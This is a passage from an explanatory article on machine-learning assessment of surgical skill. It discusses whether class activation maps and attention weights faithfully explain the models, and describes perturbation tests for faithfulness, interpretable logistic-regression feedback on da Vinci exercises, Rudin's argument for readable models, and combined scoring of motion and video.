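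The researchers coloured the instrument's path by the map's values. For one novice, the values were highest where the surgeon pulled the suture through. Their 2019 paper did the same for predicted ratings. The map for "quality of final product" highlighted several parts of a knot-tying trial, more than the map for "suture/needle handling" did, which makes sense because the quality of the product depends on the whole task.

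### Does the map describe the model?

An explanation can be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't describe what the model did, or it can be faithful to a model that used the wrong evidence. Asking surgeons whether a map looks right doesn't show which failure occurred, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues say they have not yet asked surgeons.

A class activation map is partly faithful by construction, because its values add up exactly to the class's score. The network has three layers of filters that each span three samples, so every value depends on only seven samples, or about a quarter of a second. A bright stretch therefore marks where the evidence for that class came from. But the probability of a class depends on how its score compares with the others, so a moment that adds equally to "novice" and "expert" can be bright without affecting the outcome. The map also doesn't show what the filters responded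 to. Because the network averages over time, it can hardly use the length of the trial, which is the simplest engineered measure.

Attention weights are less reliable as explanations. In Hira and colleagues' network, the LSTM updates a running summary at every frame, so a high weight on one frame may reflect something that happened much earlier. In an example from Wan and colleagues, unguided attention focused on the bottom left corner of a frame with no instrument in view.

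Testing faithfulness requires changing the input:

1. Record the network's score for a trial.
2. Replace the highlighted stretches with something neutral, such as a straight line between their end points, and record how far the score falls.
3. Repeat this many times with randomly chosen stretches of the same length.
4. Compare. If the map is faithful, removing the highlighted stretches should lower the score more than nearly all the random removals.

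The random removals are essential because an instrument that suddenly moves in a straight line looks unlike any training example, which could lower the score by itself. The study that probed EEG networks for engineered features included such a control. Google's test of its wearable model did not, because the stretches it compared differed in length. Another check is to compute the map from a copy of the network with random weights. If the two maps look the same, the map reflects the recording and not what the network learned.

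*A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a network's attention agrees with human raters. The video clips showed surgeons stitching the bladder to the urethra after removing a cancerous prostate. Trained raters marked the moments that justified a low grade, often about 30% of a clip, and the researchers measured the overlap with the network's attention by AUPRC. Random highlighting would score about 0.30. Attention scored 0.488 for handling the needle and 0.428 for driving it through tissue.

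Agreement also differed between groups of surgeons. At the hospital that supplied the training data, it was about 0.54 for operations on smaller prostates and 0.47 for larger ones. There was no such gap at a hospital in Germany, and at one in Texas agreement was higher for larger prostates.

The team then added a module that learns directly from the raters' marks which frames matter. This raised agreement on needle handling to 0.677 and slightly improved the grades in most tests. For needle driving, AUROC rose from 0.822 to 0.850 at the original hospital, from 0.800 to 0.837 in Germany and from 0.728 to 0.757 in Texas. But the module predicts what a person would highlight, while a separate part of the network produces the grade. Better agreement therefore makes the feedback more useful but not a more faithful explanation of the grade, which may be based on something else.

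### What a trainee can act on

A trainee who is told "your path was 30% longer than the expert's" has a quantity to work on and track from week to week. The number doesn't show where the extra distance came from, which might be one dropped needle or a small detour in every stitch. A highlighted stretch of video shows the trainee where to look, but not whether the problem there was speed, angle or grip, and a novice may be unable to tell.

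The two can work together. JIGSAWS marks the start and end of each gesture, so an engineer could compute path length separately for pulling the suture and for positioning the needle, then show the trainee the video of the worst gesture. The criteria in the prostate study already measure individual steps in this way. For example, a needle-handling clip counts as low skill if the surgeon grasps the needle three or more times. "You grasped the needle three times" is better feedback than a percentage or a heat map, and a program that could count grasps would not need a separate explanation for its score.

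Brown, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2020), who all work for Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci, built a system around feedback of this kind in *How to Bring Surgery to the Next Level*. They computed 43 measures of how people used the robot during exercises on a pig, leaving out any that were too hard to explain. For each exercise, they trained logistic regression to separate 93 to 122 trainees from 7 to 9 experienced users. They also trained models for skills such as using the camera or cutting with electrical energy.

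For most skills, 2 to 10 measures were enough to reach the best accuracy. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) was 80% to 98% for models of whole exercises and 76% to 95% for models of single skills. Each participant contributed one recording, so the models were always tested on new people, unlike in the JIGSAWS results above. The task was also easier, because the trainees had no experience of robotic surgery and the expert surgeons had each done more than 1,000 robotic operations. There were so few experienced users that each test fold held only one or two.

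The weights of the logistic regression are used to advise trainees. For one exercise, the advice is to move the camera more often and faster, and to apply energy in shorter, more frequent bursts. Brown and colleagues had not yet tested whether trainees who follow such advice improve. The weights only show that experienced users move the camera more. They may do so because they know what they need to see next, in which case a trainee who copies the habit will get a better score without operating any better.

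### Rudin's argument and the reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can read directly rather than on black boxes with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful quantities. In her view, a heat map shows which parts of the input a model uses but not how it uses them.

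The surgical evidence partly supports her. Logistic regression on a few measures did well in the pig exercises. On JIGSAWS, networks were somewhat better at predicting the ratings, but none beat the entropy features at classifying surgeons by experience. Hand-engineered features are not always easy to interpret. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues point out that it is unclear how entropy could help a trainee, and the 990 movement features in the infant study were no easier to interpret once a model had condensed them.

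A measure can be easy to understand and still be a poor measure of skill. Time and path length depend on the patient as well as the surgeon, so a good surgeon can score badly on a difficult operation. Trainees can also game these measures by hurrying or by pulling the thread straight through where a careful surgeon would ease it. And motion measures omit much of what makes a surgeon good. In Brown and colleagues' study, some of the experienced users were training staff who had never been surgeons but had spent 300 to 600 hours on the robot or practising with it. None of the 43 measures differed significantly between them and the expert surgeons. The researchers note that their measures don't cover sensitivity to force or clinical judgement.

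Rudin's side can fairly reply that the omissions are visible. Anyone who reads a list of measures can see that tissue damage isn't on it, and an engineer can try to add it. The attention network's dependence on one set of cataract videos became clear only when Wan and colleagues tested it on another. The case for readable measures is therefore strongest where the score has consequences, such as certifying a surgeon. It is weaker for spotting a torn membrane in a video, a task no one has reduced to a short formula.

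### Scoring motion and video together

In a study by Hu and colleagues, motion data missed a problem that was visible on video. Their networks score a surgeon continuously, using windows of 50 samples, or about 1.7 seconds. While the surgeon pulled the needle through, the motion network's score often jumped just as the video network's score fell. The pull was smooth, which resembles skill, but the video showed the tissue stretching, sometimes far enough to risk a tear. A jerk measure would presumably have scored the pull too highly as well. In the two trials that the researchers plotted, a network combining motion and video gave steadier scores that stayed closer to the surgeon's rating.

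These moment-by-moment scores are hard to check because JIGSAWS has only one set of ratings per trial. The networks learned to give every window the rating of its whole trial, as Wang and Majewicz Fey's network did with skill levels. A steady score near the final rating therefore looks accurate even if the surgeon fumbled for ten seconds and recovered. Hu and colleagues suggest having surgeons rate every ten seconds of a recording.

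Other recent work has moved towards data from real operations. *SurgFusion-Net* (2026) argues that JIGSAWS can't reproduce the moving camera and moving tissue of real surgery, and introduces two sets of skill-rated recordings from clinical robotic surgery. Its model combines the video with optical flow and an outline of each instrument, so that the background affects the score less. The 2026 paper on Gaussian process classifiers adds a newer collection of capsulorhexis videos, with six rated aspects per clip, from handling the instruments to completing the circle. It also keeps both camera views of each JIGSAWS trial in the same fold, so a model can't score well by recognising a trial it has already seen from the other angle.
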